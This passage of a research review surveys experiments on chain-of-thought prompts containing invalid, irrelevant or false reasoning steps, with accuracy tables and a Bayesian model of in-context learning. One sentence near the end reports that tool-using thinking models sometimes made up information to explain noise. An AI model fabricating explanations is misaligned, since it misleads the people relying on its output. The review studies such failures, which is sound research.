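- In a navigation problem, the rationale puts the walker at (0, 7) after a move that should end at (0, 0).
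- In a puzzle about who is lying, the name Vina becomes "Vine" in the middle of an inference.

The benchmark's creators confirmed the errors and accepted the corrections. The third is a misspelling rather than a logical error, and the other two may also be typing slips. The errors show that mistakes can get through in a prominent set of handwritten prompts, but they seem to have done little harm. Schaeffer's valid prompts had the errors removed, yet Codex's scores closely matched the published ones on every task except word sorting, which is not one of the three tasks that had errors.

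### Changing the numbers, the equations or the wording

Before Wang's study, Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh (2022) had divided rationales into components in a similar way in *Text and Patterns*. They distinguished symbols (such as numbers, dates and athletes' names), patterns (such as equations) and the remaining text. Most of their experiments used PaLM-62B, a smaller version of PaLM, and they report that GPT-3 and Codex behaved similarly. The table shows accuracy on maths problems, on judging whether sentences about sport are plausible, and on working out dates.

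| Rationales | GSM8K | Sport | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard prompting) | 10.1% | 71.1% | 31.6% |
| Original | 27.4% | 93.7% | 45.2% |
| Placeholders instead of symbols | 25.7% | 92.1% | 37.4% |
| Wrong patterns | 24.4% | 46.0% | 44.8% |
| No patterns | 21.5% | 79.0% | 34.2% |
| Patterns only | 10.0% | 74.1% | 33.5% |
| People and things that don't match the question | 16.6% | 69.2% | – |
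| Unusual word order | 23.2% | 68.3% | 30.8% |

On GSM8K, replacing the numbers in the exemplars with Greek letters, so that one problem starts with α toys instead of five, kept 90% of the gain from chain-of-thought prompting. Using wrong equations, such as 5 + 3 = 7, kept 83%. Equations without any words were no better than standard prompting. When asked how many legs five dogs, two cats and ten birds have, the model with equation-only exemplars added up the animals and answered 17. With full rationales, it wrote that dogs and cats have four legs each and birds two, and correctly answered 48.

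Wang and colleagues object that most of these changes don't make the reasoning wrong. When the rationale has Greek letters, so does the question, and the solution is still correct. The wrong equations test factual accuracy, but only in individual calculations, and the plan for solving the problem stays intact.

The sport task is a clear exception to the idea that mistakes don't matter. In the original exemplars, the rationale names the athlete's sport and then the activity's sport. If the two match, the sentence is plausible. Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh changed the activity's sport to a wrong one, for example from basketball to soccer. Accuracy fell from 93.7% to 46.0%, which is slightly below chance for a yes-or-no task and 25 points below standard prompting, so the retained gain is −111%.

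A mistaken sum in a prompt doesn't teach the model a new way to add, and the model can still follow the rest of the solution. In the sport task, comparing the two sports is the entire method, so an error in the comparison means the reasoning no longer supports the answer. This was also one of the tasks on which prompts by Wei's three writers produced quite different results.

Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh conclude that the model may use the steps mainly to identify the task, rather than to learn how to solve it. *What Makes Chain-of-Thought Prompting Effective?* (Madaan, Hermann and Yazdanbakhsh, 2023) reaches the same conclusion. The writer still matters, because if the exemplars are the model's only description of a task, a misleading rationale describes the wrong task.

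Wording can matter a lot even when the content is correct. Prompts rewritten in the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*, such as "With 5 toys, Shawn started", kept 76% of the gain from chain-of-thought prompting on GSM8K, where the equations still contained the solution. The same change removed the whole gain on the sport and date tasks, where the answer comes from the sentences themselves.

### Longer and shorter rationales

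Jin, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Reasoning Step Length on Large Language Models*, argue that the number of steps matters more than whether the steps are correct. They had GPT-4 lengthen rationales with up to five kinds of extra step: explaining words, rereading the question, restating the situation so far, writing an equation and checking the answer. In their main tests, they ran GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, on eight datasets.

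With Wei's handwritten exemplars, the extra steps raised accuracy on GSM8K from 64.7% to 70.1%, and on AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems, from 55% to 62.5%. With exemplars from Zhang's automatic method, GSM8K accuracy rose from 65.8% to 78.8%. Some scores fell, although the paper reports improvement on all datasets. The handwritten prompt dropped from 92.1% to 89.0% on SingleEq, another maths set, and the automatic prompt lost about one point on AQuA and two on joining last letters. The scores for the longer prompts also come from whichever number of steps worked best on each dataset, which overstates the benefit of adding steps.

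The experiment also doesn't isolate length. Jin and colleagues say they added no new information, but checking an answer and setting up an equation are ways of solving a problem. One of their sample questions asks whether someone in Tokyo could take a taxi to a museum in New York, and the rationale adds that Tokyo is the capital of Japan. The gain could come from the kind of steps added as much as from their number.

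The benefit may not require exemplars. In a prompt without any, adding "you must think more steps" to the usual step-by-step instruction raised GSM8K accuracy from 64.1% to 76.1%, which is 6 points higher than with the lengthened handwritten exemplars.

To test shorter rationales, Jin and colleagues had GPT-4 merge pairs of neighbouring sentences without losing information. Accuracy fell to roughly the level of zero-shot chain-of-thought. Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh wrote shorter prompts themselves, mostly with better results. When they kept the same questions and shortened only the rationales, PaLM-62B's accuracy on dates rose from 44.7% to 51.3%. On GSM8K, where they had to use different questions, PaLM 540B's accuracy rose from 53.2% to 56.2%, but Codex's fell from 65.6% to 62.5%.

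Neither adding nor removing steps reliably helps. Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh used their earlier experiments to choose which words to drop, whereas Jin's group merged sentences at random. A short rationale can probably work if it keeps the steps the model needs to imitate.

### Long but wrong

The claim that a rationale's length matters more than its accuracy rests on a weak test. Jin and colleagues put one error into each exemplar and measured the effect on GPT-3.5 Turbo. In their maths example, Joan has 10 books and Tom has 38. The altered rationale writes "10 + 8 = 48", but its next sentence gives the correct sum, 10 + 38 = 48. The exemplar therefore still contains the right method and answer, and the error looks like a missing digit.

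They report a minimal effect on arithmetic, but on logic problems like the coin flips, they found that one mistake often broke the whole chain of reasoning. As with the sport task, the harm was greatest where each step directly determines the answer. That fits poorly with their conclusion that a chain's length matters more than its accuracy.

Another of their experiments is a harsher test of bad rationales, though they present it as a test of whether the question matters. In one altered exemplar printed in the paper, Wendy uploads 66 pictures and puts 89 of them into one album, which is impossible. The rationale instead starts from 54 pictures, subtracts 27 to get 12, and ends with 7 pictures in each of 6 albums, so almost none of its arithmetic is consistent. Yet changes like this to the handwritten prompt lowered accuracy only from 64.7% to 62.1% on GSM8K and from 93.5% to 92.9% on MultiArith.

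The irrelevant numbers in Wang's prompt hurt text-davinci-002 far more, which kept 37% of its gain from chain-of-thought prompting on GSM8K. But text-davinci-003 kept 81% with the same prompt. The other study used GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is newer than both, so the difference between the studies' results may be mostly due to the models.

### Do exemplars mainly convey a format?

Wang and colleagues infer that the model had already learned to reason during its original training, and that the exemplars mostly specify an output format. Whether this is right depends on what "format" includes. The researchers use the word broadly, so that the steps must also be in order and concern the question. A narrower meaning, writing some steps and ending with "The answer is", would not explain their results. The irrelevant rationales had that format too, but with text-davinci-002 they did worse than no rationales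 on GSM8K and only slightly better on Bamboogle. The broader meaning includes two of the properties that people usually have in mind when they call a rationale well written.

Some later results support the idea that the reasoning ability comes from earlier training. *Larger Language Models Don't Care How You Think* (2024) gave GPT-4o exemplars with randomised reasoning and labels for identifying emotions and moral concerns in text. A manual check found the model's reasoning to be reasonable 89% of the time on the emotion task and 81% on the moral one, compared with 95% and 99% with proper exemplars. But on the moral task, the share of labels that reasonably followed from the reasoning fell from 87% to 48%. The model could still write plausible reasoning without good exemplars, but it evidently needed them to learn how to turn that reasoning into a label.

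Other results show that models use more than the format. *From Harm to Help* (2025) reports that models trained to reason sometimes copy intermediate steps, and even conclusions, from exemplars that resemble the new question. In one case, an exemplar with a correct rationale was about splitting the digits 1 to 8 into two groups with sums near 18. The new problem also mentioned the digits 1 to 8 but asked about divisibility by 22. The model wrongly carried over the sum of 18 because the two questions looked alike.

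Exemplars do not always convey a format, either. *Watch Your Steps* (2024) had to add a sentence telling newer instruction-trained models to follow the layout of the BIG-Bench Hard exemplars carefully, because the models did not always do so.

Wang and colleagues point out a worrying implication of the format explanation. If the invalid exemplars had been meant as instructions to reason in that strange way, the model would have failed to follow them. Relying on reasoning learned in training is useful when the prompt contains mistakes, but it's a problem when a user wants the model to follow an unfamiliar procedure.

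Tasks that the model must learn from the examples would be a better test than familiar maths of whether rationales need to be valid, but rationales can fail on such tasks for reasons other than invalidity. In *The Curse of CoT* (2025), dummy rationales did better than real ones on two such tasks, MiniARC and COGS. Real rationales didn't help on either task, so neither can show whether valid rationales work better than invalid ones.

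### What one set of bad rationales can prove

Wang's group and Schaeffer's group each wrote only one invalid version of each prompt, which is a limitation because scores can vary with the writer. Ye and Durrett's sets of explanations for GSM8K, which all ended in correct answers, had scores up to 8.3 points apart. Wang's invalid set scored 9 points below the original, only slightly more than that gap. Another writer's invalid rationales might have lowered the score by 3 points or by 15. Running the same text on four models doesn't separate the effect of invalid reasoning from the effect of the particular wording, because the wording is the same each time. A better experiment would have several people each write a valid and an invalid set.

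Wang and colleagues wrote the invalid rationales by hand because they could not find a way to generate them automatically for these informal problems. They left out coin flips and last letters, where the steps all have nearly the same wording and the question fixes their order. So their results don't cover the coin-flip task, on which Wei's writers differed most.

Another complication is that the model might be learning from the correct final answers instead of the rationales. In Wang's invalid maths prompt, seven of the eight answers are still right, and the exception, a question about golf balls, ends with 37 instead of 33. In the invalid Bamboogle prompt, only two of the four answers are right. One of its rationales gives intoxication as the fashion designer Gianni Versace's cause of death, on the grounds that his label Versus began in the year Michael Jackson died. If correct answers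 explained the result, this prompt should have done much worse, but it still kept 76% of the gain.

The findings about relevance are harder to interpret because replacing the numbers in a maths rationale also changed its final answer. The question about Leah's chocolates, for example, was given the answer 21. The drop to 27.5% therefore reflects both irrelevant steps and wrong answers. Only the version with irrelevant wording kept both the original numbers and the correct answers. Its score of 32.8% probably gives a better estimate of how much irrelevance reduces accuracy on GSM8K.

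### Later repetitions

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025) report the closest repetition so far in *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought*. They tested models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families, released in 2024. They used rules to write false rationales but kept the right answers. The rules swapped plus with minus and multiplication with division in maths problems, added 30 days in date problems, and changed "flipped" to "not flipped" in coin-flip problems. They also made prompts with correct rationales and wrong answers.

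With four or five exemplars, neither false rationales nor wrong answers made much difference, as in the earlier studies. When Yang and colleagues increased the number to 40, using extra exemplars written by GPT-4, false rationales halved accuracy on GSM8K and date questions. Wrong answers lowered accuracy nearly as much on those tasks, and had the largest effect of all on coin flips, because the model learned to give the opposite answer. False rationales had little effect on coin flips, contrary to what Jin and colleagues reported.

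This suggests that invalid rationales have a small effect partly because the prompts are small. Forty exemplars with the same mistake override what the model learned in training, but a few bad ones don't. The swapped operators also give the model a consistent wrong rule to learn, unlike Wang's handwritten rationales, which go wrong in various ways. The experiment varied only the number of exemplars, so it can't show how much this consistency contributed.

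They also tried maths problems with exemplars from other tasks, such as sport and coin flips. Some of these prompts scored close to the maths exemplars and much better than asking for steps without exemplars, which supports the format explanation. Kojima's group had found the reverse with text-davinci-002, which scored much lower on MultiArith with commonsense exemplars than with none. Those exemplars also called for a different kind of answer from the maths problems.

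In most results on current prompts of ordinary size, invalid reasoning steps make little difference, and *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) found that even noisy exemplars rarely lowered the performance of Qwen2.5 models much. Other researchers have found much larger drops when they inserted false or irrelevant steps into otherwise correct rationales.

A correct exemplar isn't always useful. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) altered the inputs of exemplars in logic problems while keeping the exemplars correct. At the difficulty level where Llama 3.1 8B did worst, it scored 53.0% without exemplars, 57.8% with eight original ones and 51.9% when all eight were altered. The last score varied by 3.5 points between runs, so the altered exemplars may not have been worse than none, but they no longer helped as the originals had. At the easiest level, the same kind of change made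 no difference.

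## Prompts with false or irrelevant steps inserted

Zhou, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?*, found some of the largest drops in accuracy. They added false or irrelevant sentences to correct rationales without changing the questions, the original steps or the answers, so any loss of accuracy must come from the additions.

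Their dataset, NoRa (for "noisy rationales"), has 26,391 questions in three families:

- **Maths:** adding numbers in base 9 or base 11.
- **Symbolic:** translating commands such as "walk right twice" into a sequence of action codes. In one version the new sequences are as long as those in the exemplars, and in the other they are longer.
- **Commonsense:** working out family relations, such as what a husband's son's son is.

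An irrelevant step is true but useless, like a sentence about the Earth's five oceans after a sum that comes to 5. A false step is on topic but wrong. The researchers used GPT-4 to write both kinds and added them at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8 times the number of original steps, so a maths rationale with eight steps gained two, four or six more. At the highest ratio, 6 of its 14 steps were irrelevant or false.

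One exemplar adds 86 and 57 in base 9, which uses only the digits 0 to 8. The table shows the steps, slightly shortened, with two false ones inserted.

| Original step | Inserted after it |
|---|---|
| 6 + 7 = 13 in base 10. | 13 + 8 = 21. |
| 13 is one nine and 4 over, so the digit is 4 and the carry is 1. | – |
| 8 + 5 + 1 = 14 in base 10. | – |
| 14 is one nine and 5 over, so the digit is 5 and the carry is 1. | 5 + 9 = 14. |
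| The leading digit is 1, so the answer is 154. | – |

The equation "5 + 9 = 14" is true in base 10 but not in base 9, where there is no digit 9 and the total is written as 15. The correct steps also use base-10 sums, but they label them as base 10 and then convert the result. The inserted steps leave out the label and the conversion, which is a mistake a model that usually works in base 10 would tend to make anyway.

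### How far accuracy fell

The main tests used a June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo with three exemplars. The model answered 300 questions per task, five times each. In the table, "few" means a ratio of 0.3 and "many" means 0.8.

| Task | No exemplars | Correct rationales | Few irrelevant | Many irrelevant | Few false | Many false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base 9 | 7.2% | 46.4% | 39.3% | 26.6% | 23.2% | 6.0% |
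| Base 11 | 5.5% | 23.9% | 19.1% | 10.7% | 14.0% | 3.6% |
| Symbolic, equal length | 8.8% | 32.7% | 28.1% | 23.0% | 29.1% | 22.7% |
| Symbolic, longer | 0.0% | 9.2% | 6.3% | 6.0% | 7.0% | 6.0% |
| Commonsense | 40.0% | 45.7% | 44.3% | 41.4% | 36.7% | 28.3% |

Zhou and colleagues did not test standard prompting, so in this section retained gain means the share of the improvement over their baseline, a request to reason step by step without exemplars. On base 9, exemplars with many irrelevant steps kept 49% of the gain, and those with many false steps kept none. The 1.2-point difference between 6.0% and 7.2% could be due to chance.

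Prompts for the symbolic tasks kept more of the gain from correct rationales, 58% to 65% even with many added steps, and false steps did about as much harm as irrelevant ones. On the commonsense task, even a few false steps lowered accuracy below the score with no exemplars, and many false steps lowered it to almost 12 points below that score. Correct rationales had added only 5.7 points on this task, so expressing the loss as a percentage of the gain would not be very informative.

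A careful annotator would write far fewer than six false steps in a rationale. In a separate test on base 9, the researchers added between one and six steps. Adding one irrelevant step did not lower accuracy, but adding one false step to each exemplar lowered it from 46.4% to 34.8%, a sizeable loss that still left 70% of the gain.

The irrelevant steps, such as a mention of the six types of quark, are also unlike what most people would add when explaining a sum. Zhou and colleagues therefore tried additions closer to the subject. With many steps per rationale, accuracy on base 9 was 26.6% for unrelated facts, 30.6% for remarks about number systems, and 33.0% for remarks about the method itself, such as why carrying is essential. So even on-topic commentary lowered accuracy by 13 points. Some of that commentary was false, however, including a sample remark that equates 11 in base 9 with 99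 in decimal, when it is 10.

Jin's longer rationales often helped GPT-3.5 Turbo, but their extra steps did some of the solving. Zhou's remarks did none.

### Three other models

The researchers repeated three of the tasks at a noise ratio of 0.5 on Gemini-Pro, Llama 2 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, all current in early 2024.

| Model | Task | No exemplars | Correct rationales | Irrelevant steps | False steps |
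|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro | Base 9 | 12.7% | 88.0% | 72.3% | 21.2% |
| | Symbolic, equal length | 9.3% | 44.5% | 38.9% | 36.7% |
| | Commonsense | 42.9% | 55.6% | 53.2% | 33.5% |
| Llama 2 | Base 9 | 1.7% | 4.9% | 2.8% | 2.7% |
| | Symbolic, equal length | 4.7% | 10.1% | 8.7% | 9.1% |
| | Commonsense | 35.0% | 42.3% | 41.9% | 40.2% |
| Mixtral | Base 9 | 3.9% | 27.5% | 16.3% | 3.7% |
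| | Symbolic, equal length | 8.3% | 19.3% | 17.9% | 15.1% |
| | Commonsense | 24.2% | 37.5% | 34.9% | 31.1% |

Gemini-Pro learned base-9 addition from three correct exemplars far better than GPT-3.5 did, but its score fell by 67 points when the exemplars contained false steps. Llama 2's score on base 9 fell only a little, because correct exemplars had raised it only a little. On the commonsense task, Gemini-Pro, like GPT-3.5, scored lower with false steps than with no exemplars, while Llama 2 and Mixtral kept at least half of their gains from correct exemplars.

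### Mismatched rationales

Zhou and colleagues also tested prompts in which every sentence was correct but the parts were mismatched. They shuffled the questions, rationales or answers among the three exemplars, so a question about one sum might come with the working for another.

| Task | Original | Questions shuffled | Rationales shuffled | Answers shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base 9 | 46.4% | 45.5% | 34.5% | 35.7% |
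| Base 11 | 23.9% | 24.8% | 21.6% | 21.1% |
| Symbolic, equal length | 32.7% | 32.7% | 32.8% | 32.3% |
| Symbolic, longer | 9.2% | 7.0% | 6.2% | 6.3% |
| Commonsense | 45.7% | 38.7% | 39.7% | 39.8% |

The published table gives the loss from shuffled answers on base 11 as 11.7 points, but the accuracies differ by only 2.8.

On every task except the longer symbolic one, mismatched rationales did less harm than even a few false steps. This is probably because false steps introduce errors into the procedure, while the three mismatched rationales together still show the same correct base-9 addition, whichever questions they follow.

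The researchers' conclusion that shuffled exemplars are better than none holds for four of the tasks, but on the commonsense task all three shuffled prompts scored slightly below the 40.0% baseline.

Zhang and colleagues had run a similar test in 2022, and accuracy fell much further, from 91.7% to 73.8% with shuffled questions, 43.8% with shuffled rationales and 17.0% with shuffled answers. They concluded that rationale and answer must agree. Shuffling clearly can do harm, but their model was older and their task different, so it is hard to know why their losses were so much larger.

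### Why rechecking and voting gave little protection

A model that reasons well without help might detect the bad steps, or a majority vote over several of its answers might cancel out their effect. Zhou and colleagues tested several existing methods of each kind on GPT-3.5.

Self-correction worked poorly. One version told the model to review its previous answer, find problems with it and improve it. With correct rationales in the prompt, this cut base-9 accuracy from 46.4% to 24.3%, evidently because the model changed many right answers to wrong ones. With many false steps in the prompt, it raised accuracy only from 6.0% to 12.3%. Another version had the model rewrite the exemplars before using them. In the published example, the rewrite removes the false sums but also replaces the short, regular steps with a long explanation. With correct rationales, this version reduced accuracy to 26.2%.

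Self-consistency, or voting, helped most when the rationales were correct. With five samples, base-9 accuracy rose from 46.4% to 61.5% with correct rationales, from 23.2% to 32.7% with few false steps, and from 6.0% to 7.5% with many. Voting removes mistakes that vary from sample to sample, but if the prompt pushes the model towards a wrong answer, most of the samples will be wrong and voting can't correct them. Making the model's output less random had a similar effect. At the lowest randomness setting, accuracy reached 61.0% with correct rationales but only 5.0% with many false steps.

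### Repairing the exemplars

Zhou and colleagues argue that the model needs outside help to find the noise, and that one clean exemplar is the least that will do. Their method, CD-CoT (contrastive denoising with noisy chain-of-thought), has four steps:

1. **Rewrite.** The model sees the clean exemplar beside a noisy one. The prompt explains that the second has a "distracted explanation" but a correct answer, and asks for a correct explanation modelled on the first. The model does this five times for each noisy exemplar.
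2. **Select.** The method discards rewrites that no longer reach the exemplar's known answer and picks two of the rest at random.
3. **Reason.** The selected rewrites form two different prompts, each with the clean exemplar added. The model answers the new question five times in all, split between the two prompts.
4. **Vote.** The most common answer wins.

Across all tasks and noise levels, CD-CoT raised GPT-3.5's accuracy by an average of 17.8 points over the unrepaired prompts. Repairing the prompts accounts for only part of this gain, because the method also adds a fourth exemplar and a vote. A breakdown for the base-9 task separates the effects of these three changes.

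| Prompt | Many irrelevant steps | Many false steps |
|---|---|---|
| Three noisy exemplars | 26.6% | 6.0% |
| With one clean exemplar added | 36.2% | 16.1% |
| With the noisy ones also rewritten | 46.5% | 37.0% |
| With voting as well (full method) | 58.3% | 47.0% |

When exemplars contain false steps, rewriting them accounts for about half of the 41-point improvement. Rewriting doesn't fully restore the exemplars, since prompts with four clean exemplars scored 50.8% without voting and 67.3% with it.

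A prompt with only one clean exemplar scored 24.8%. Adding three exemplars full of false steps therefore lowered the score, while adding three full of irrelevant steps raised it. Someone with one good exemplar and several that contain false steps would do better to fix the false steps or leave those exemplars out.

When prompts contained many false steps, the method used about 5,600 tokens (the word fragments that models process) per base-9 question, compared with 900 for the plain prompt. The selection step checks only the final answer, so a rewrite that reaches the right answer by bad reasoning will pass. The method also needs a fairly capable model. With irrelevant steps at the middle ratio, the method lowered Mixtral's base-9 accuracy from 16.3% to 8.7%.

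GPT-3.5 also struggled to produce the clean exemplar itself, answering one base-9 question correctly in 2 of 50 attempts. With the middle ratio of false steps, the method scored 47.0% when one of those two solutions served as the clean exemplar and 58.7% with a handwritten one, so writing a single rationale by hand raised the score on this task by almost 12 points.

### Why the two kinds of experiment disagree

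Chain-of-thought prompting kept about three quarters of its gain with Wang's invalid rationales, but could lose all of it with Zhou's false steps. The number of errors explains some of this difference. With one false step per exemplar, GPT-3.5 kept 70% of its base-9 gain, close to the share kept with Wang's rationales on GSM8K. The baselines differ, so the comparison is rough.

But the single errors that Jin and colleagues inserted barely affected performance on ordinary arithmetic, while Zhou's single false step lowered scores by 11.6 points. The size of the effect must therefore depend on something besides the number of errors.

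One possible explanation is that models are more familiar with some tasks than others. A model that learned to solve school word problems in training can solve them despite a bad rationale, but one that scores 7.2% on base-9 addition without exemplars has to get the method from the prompt. Zhou and colleagues also tested three tasks outside NoRa, which allow a comparison within one study.

| Task | No exemplars | Correct rationales | Noisy rationales |
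|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 84.3% | 87.7% | 84.3% |
| Blocksworld (planning how to stack blocks) | 2.0% | 25.0% | 13.0% |
| Dyck languages (closing nested brackets) | 12.4% | 40.8% | 29.2% |

Noise lowered scores by 3.4 points on GSM8K and by about 12 on each of the less familiar tasks, as the familiarity explanation predicts. However, the correct exemplars had added only 3.4 points on GSM8K, so the noise erased their whole benefit. Familiarity limits how much there is to lose, but this test doesn't show that it preserves the gain. With only 300 questions, a 3.4-point difference is also little more than chance would produce.

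The shuffling test supports the same explanation. In base-9 addition, a rationale taken from a different sum still shows the rule, and the model kept 70% of its gain. When Wang's group gave text-davinci-002 rationales that belonged to other word problems, the whole gain on GSM8K disappeared. Word problems share no single rule, so a rationale for one shows the model little about how to solve another.

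On the commonsense task, GPT-3.5 did worse with exemplars containing false steps, such as "uncle's niece is nephew", than with no exemplars. Its score of 40.0% without exemplars shows some knowledge of family relationships, which should have allowed it to ignore such steps.

Part of the explanation may be that the task is less familiar than it looks. In one exemplar, Francisco is Lynn's son's father's brother, and the expected answer is "brother". If Lynn is the mother, most people would say "brother-in-law", which is what GPT-3.5 wrote when it reworked that rationale. The model may need the prompt to show which answers count as correct. That would explain why good exemplars help, but it wouldn't explain why bad ones do worse than none.

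Even correct rationales may suit commonsense questions poorly. One method Zhou's group tested hides random words in the exemplars and has the model fill them in. On noisy commonsense exemplars, the model sometimes left out the rationale and wrote only the answer. This method, which also uses voting, averaged 57.8% on prompts with irrelevant steps and 56.3% on prompts with false ones, while ordinary voting with correct rationales reached 52.0%.

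A second possible explanation is that noisy rationales contradict themselves. Wang's invalid rationales are wrong, but each follows a single line of reasoning. A noisy rationale mixes sound steps with steps that conflict with them, and nothing in the prompt indicates which ones the model should follow.

Zhou and colleagues tried to avoid inserting false steps that contradicted the rest of the rationale. On the symbolic tasks, for example, they made the false step about a different word, so a rationale explaining "right" might include the claim that "left" means turning right. False steps did no more harm than irrelevant ones on those tasks, as we would expect if contradiction causes the harm. The false steps inserted in the maths examples don't contradict the previous line either, but "5 + 9 = 14" conflicts with the rule that base 9 has no digit 9. In maths, false steps did far more harm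 than irrelevant ones.

Contradiction still can't be the whole explanation, because irrelevant facts contradict nothing, yet inserting many of them removed half of the base-9 gain. Coherent but wrong steps can also lower accuracy. *Rephrase and Respond* (2023) reports that GPT-4 clearly became less accurate at joining last letters when given one exemplar whose steps referred to first letters but whose answer was still correct. The written steps are the whole method for this task, so the result fits the first explanation better than the second.

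A third difference is that Zhou's errors follow a pattern. The false steps in the maths prompts are nearly all extra base-10 sums. Those in the family prompts are worded like the true rules, and at the highest ratio a typical rationale has four false rules and two true ones. Wang's invalid rationales have no such pattern. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, patterned errors overrode the model's training only when there were many exemplars. In the base-9 problems, though, training already inclines the model towards base 10, and so do the false steps.

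Regularity could also explain the commonsense result, if the model learns to add a false rule after each true one. One of the printed base-9 outputs looks like this kind of copying. After seeing a noisy exemplar, GPT-3.5 added 67 and 25 correctly up to the last column, then wrote an unnecessary sum, 1 + 1 + 0 = 2, and answered 203 instead of 103. In another output, though, it reversed the digits and gave 48 for 84, and two outputs are too few to settle whether the model is copying a pattern.

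Familiarity probably explains most of the difference between GSM8K and base 9, while contradiction and regularity help explain why false steps are usually worse than irrelevant ones. To separate these factors properly, researchers would have to test both kinds of alteration on the same problems with the same model. They would also need to leave the errors unmarked, as both groups did, because pointing out and explaining an error can change its effect. *A Theoretical Understanding of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) found that showing a model wrong reasoning generally helped less without an explanation of the error.

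### Models of 2025 and 2026

Nobody seems to have repeated Zhou's accuracy tests on current models. *FACT-E* (Sun, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) reuses NoRa's maths and commonsense problems to test a way of filtering out flawed rationales rather than to measure how much they lower accuracy. Current models can very likely add in base 9 without exemplars, so a fair repetition would need tasks as unfamiliar to them as base 9 was to GPT-3.5.

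Recent experiments mostly insert the errors into a partial solution that the model has to continue, rather than into the exemplars. *Fragile Thoughts* (Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) tested 13 models this way on maths problems. Calculation errors reduced small models' accuracy by 50–60% and larger models' by much less, while superfluous steps reduced accuracy by only 0–6% even in the smallest models. Irrelevant steps did far more harm in Zhou's exemplars, perhaps because a model learning from exemplars treats a useless sentence as part of the method, while a model continuing a solution can ignore it.

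*Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) found that reasoning models, especially larger ones, usually recovered when their own reasoning was damaged, and that expressions of doubt played a central part in the recovery. The same models may not doubt a bad exemplar, however, because skill at reasoning doesn't always bring resistance to noise. *AgentNoiseBench* (2026), which tests models that use software tools, found that models with a thinking mode were less robust than those without one in most settings. The thinking models often failed to filter out the noise, and some made up information to explain it.

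## Mathematical models of how errors in examples affect answers

Models seem to resist bad exemplars on familiar tasks and follow them on unfamiliar ones. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) offered a theory that would explain this. In their view, exemplars help a model identify which of the tasks in its training data it should do, rather than teaching it a new one.

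The theory starts from the fact that sentences in one document usually share a hidden theme or format. A short biography, for instance, tends to go from name to nationality to occupation. To predict the next word well, a model has to infer that pattern from the text so far. It can do the same with a prompt that gives Einstein's nationality, then Gandhi's, and then breaks off after "Marie Curie was". In symbols,

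p(answer | prompt) = Σ p(answer | task, prompt) × p(task | prompt)

where the sum runs over all the tasks the model might be facing. If the exemplars e₁ to e_K are independent of one another once the task is fixed, Bayes' rule gives the second factor:

p(task | e₁, …, e_K) ∝ p(task) × p(e₁ | task) × … × p(e_K | task)

The prior, p(task), is the probability of the task before the model sees any exemplars. *Unveiling the Statistical Foundations of Chain-of-Thought Prompting Methods* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) extended the theory to exemplars with rationales. Each e then includes the written steps, so a false step changes that exemplar's factor.

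### A calculation with two tasks

Suppose the exemplars could come from only two tasks, the one the annotator intends, such as addition in base 9, and a rival, such as addition in base 10. As invented numbers, let a correct exemplar be 10 times as probable under the intended task, and a false step 20 times as probable under the rival. An exemplar with one false step then multiplies the odds on the intended task by 10/20, which halves them.

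| Three exemplars | Odds multiplied by | Unfamiliar task (prior 10%) | Familiar task (prior 99%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 1,000 | 99.1% | 99.999% |
| One false step in total | 50 | 84.7% | 99.98% |
| One false step in each | 0.125 | 1.4% | 92.5% |

The same three flawed exemplars mislead the model about the unfamiliar task but barely affect the familiar one. A model that always gives the most probable answer would also do as well when that answer's probability is 84.7% as when it is 99.1%, so a few errors might have no visible effect until there are enough to make another answer the most probable.

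If the flawed exemplars all repeat one mistake, the probability of the intended task falls from the 99% prior to 86% after four exemplars, 44% after seven, and nearly zero after 40. This fits Yang's result with 40 false rationales, though accuracy on GSM8K only halved. Varied mistakes do less harm in this calculation because no single alternative task gains probability from all of them.

### How well the theory fits real models

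Xie and colleagues proved that predictions approach the best possible accuracy as the number of exemplars grows, provided each exemplar distinguishes the intended task clearly enough to outweigh the noise from unnatural transitions between exemplars. The proof assumes that the model reproduces its training distribution exactly, that the training text comes from a simple random process, and that the intended task is among those in training.

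In tests on small models and artificial text, accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples, but the models failed on tasks outside their training data. Large models are less limited. Stanford AI Lab reports that GPT-3 learned almost perfectly to label sports as animals and vegetables as sports, a pairing it is unlikely to have seen in training. The lab suggests that a model may combine several familiar patterns into a new one.

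The simple formula also ignores the order of exemplars, because multiplying the factors gives the same result in any order. But reordering the same four exemplars changed accuracy by 10–40% in Xie's own tests, and order also mattered in Wei's coin-flip task for exemplars by two of the writers.

More direct tests of the Bayesian theory have given conflicting results. When the order of the data carries no information, any Bayesian learner's average prediction should not drift as it sees more samples drawn from its own predictions. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* tested for this property, and according to *AutoElicit* (2024), large models violated it. But Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) found that a family of Bayesian predictors captures the behaviour of models trained on mixtures of tasks. The theory is probably a useful approximation for large models, but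 not one that could predict a score.

If exemplars work by identifying the task, correct exemplars should fail when they fit several tasks. For example, "Japan → Tokyo, France → Paris" could mean capitals or largest cities. This prediction held up on a large recent model. In *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting*, Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026) gave Qwen3-235B eight exemplars that matched countries with sports. The model scored 60.2% when the sports were distinctive national ones and 20.2% when the link was ambiguous. None of these exemplars had rationales, but good reasoning steps could plausibly help by removing this kind of ambiguity.

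### How many exemplars noisy steps require

Hu and colleagues proved an upper limit on the error that comes from having to infer the task. The limit shrinks exponentially with the number of exemplars and grows with the inverse square root of the task's prior probability, so a task 100 times rarer in training has a limit 10 times as high. Their proof assumes that the exemplars come from the intended task, so it doesn't cover mistaken rationales.

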